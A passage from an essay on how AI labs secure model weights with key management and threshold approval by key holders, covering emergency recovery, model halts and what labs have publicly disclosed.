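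None of these designs should delay a halt, because stopping a model doesn't require its key. In an emergency, the holders restore a lost copy, replace a leaked key or approve repaired software. Ordinary restarts shouldn't have to wait for the holders, who could approve a list of software and machines for 90 days at a time. After an approval expired, a server that restarted couldn't reload the model, but servers already running would continue, so the lab would still need a system that can stop them.

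### What labs have disclosed

Very little is public about how labs hold the keys to their weights. OpenAI's 2024 description of its research computers mentions a key management service. OpenAI and Anthropic both require approvals for access to weights. These approvals control who may use a system, and a lab can require them even if one key service holds the whole key.

No leading lab appears to have published how many people can authorise the use of its keys, how many must agree, or whether any of them work outside the company. It is also unclear whether any lab uses secret sharing for its weights, who can change the key service's approved list, or when anyone last tested recovery from a backup. The answers may differ between models, and between a lab's own computers and those it rents. Where a lab relies on a cloud company's key service, some of that company's staff and software should also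 be counted.

A lab can reasonably keep the holders' names secret, because a kidnapper could use a published list to choose targets. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify. IANA publishes its thresholds, its recovery plans and even its PIN, and the safety of the root key doesn't depend on hiding any of them. A lab could publish the capture and blocking numbers for its weights, the share of holders who are outsiders and the date of the last successful test without helping a thief much.
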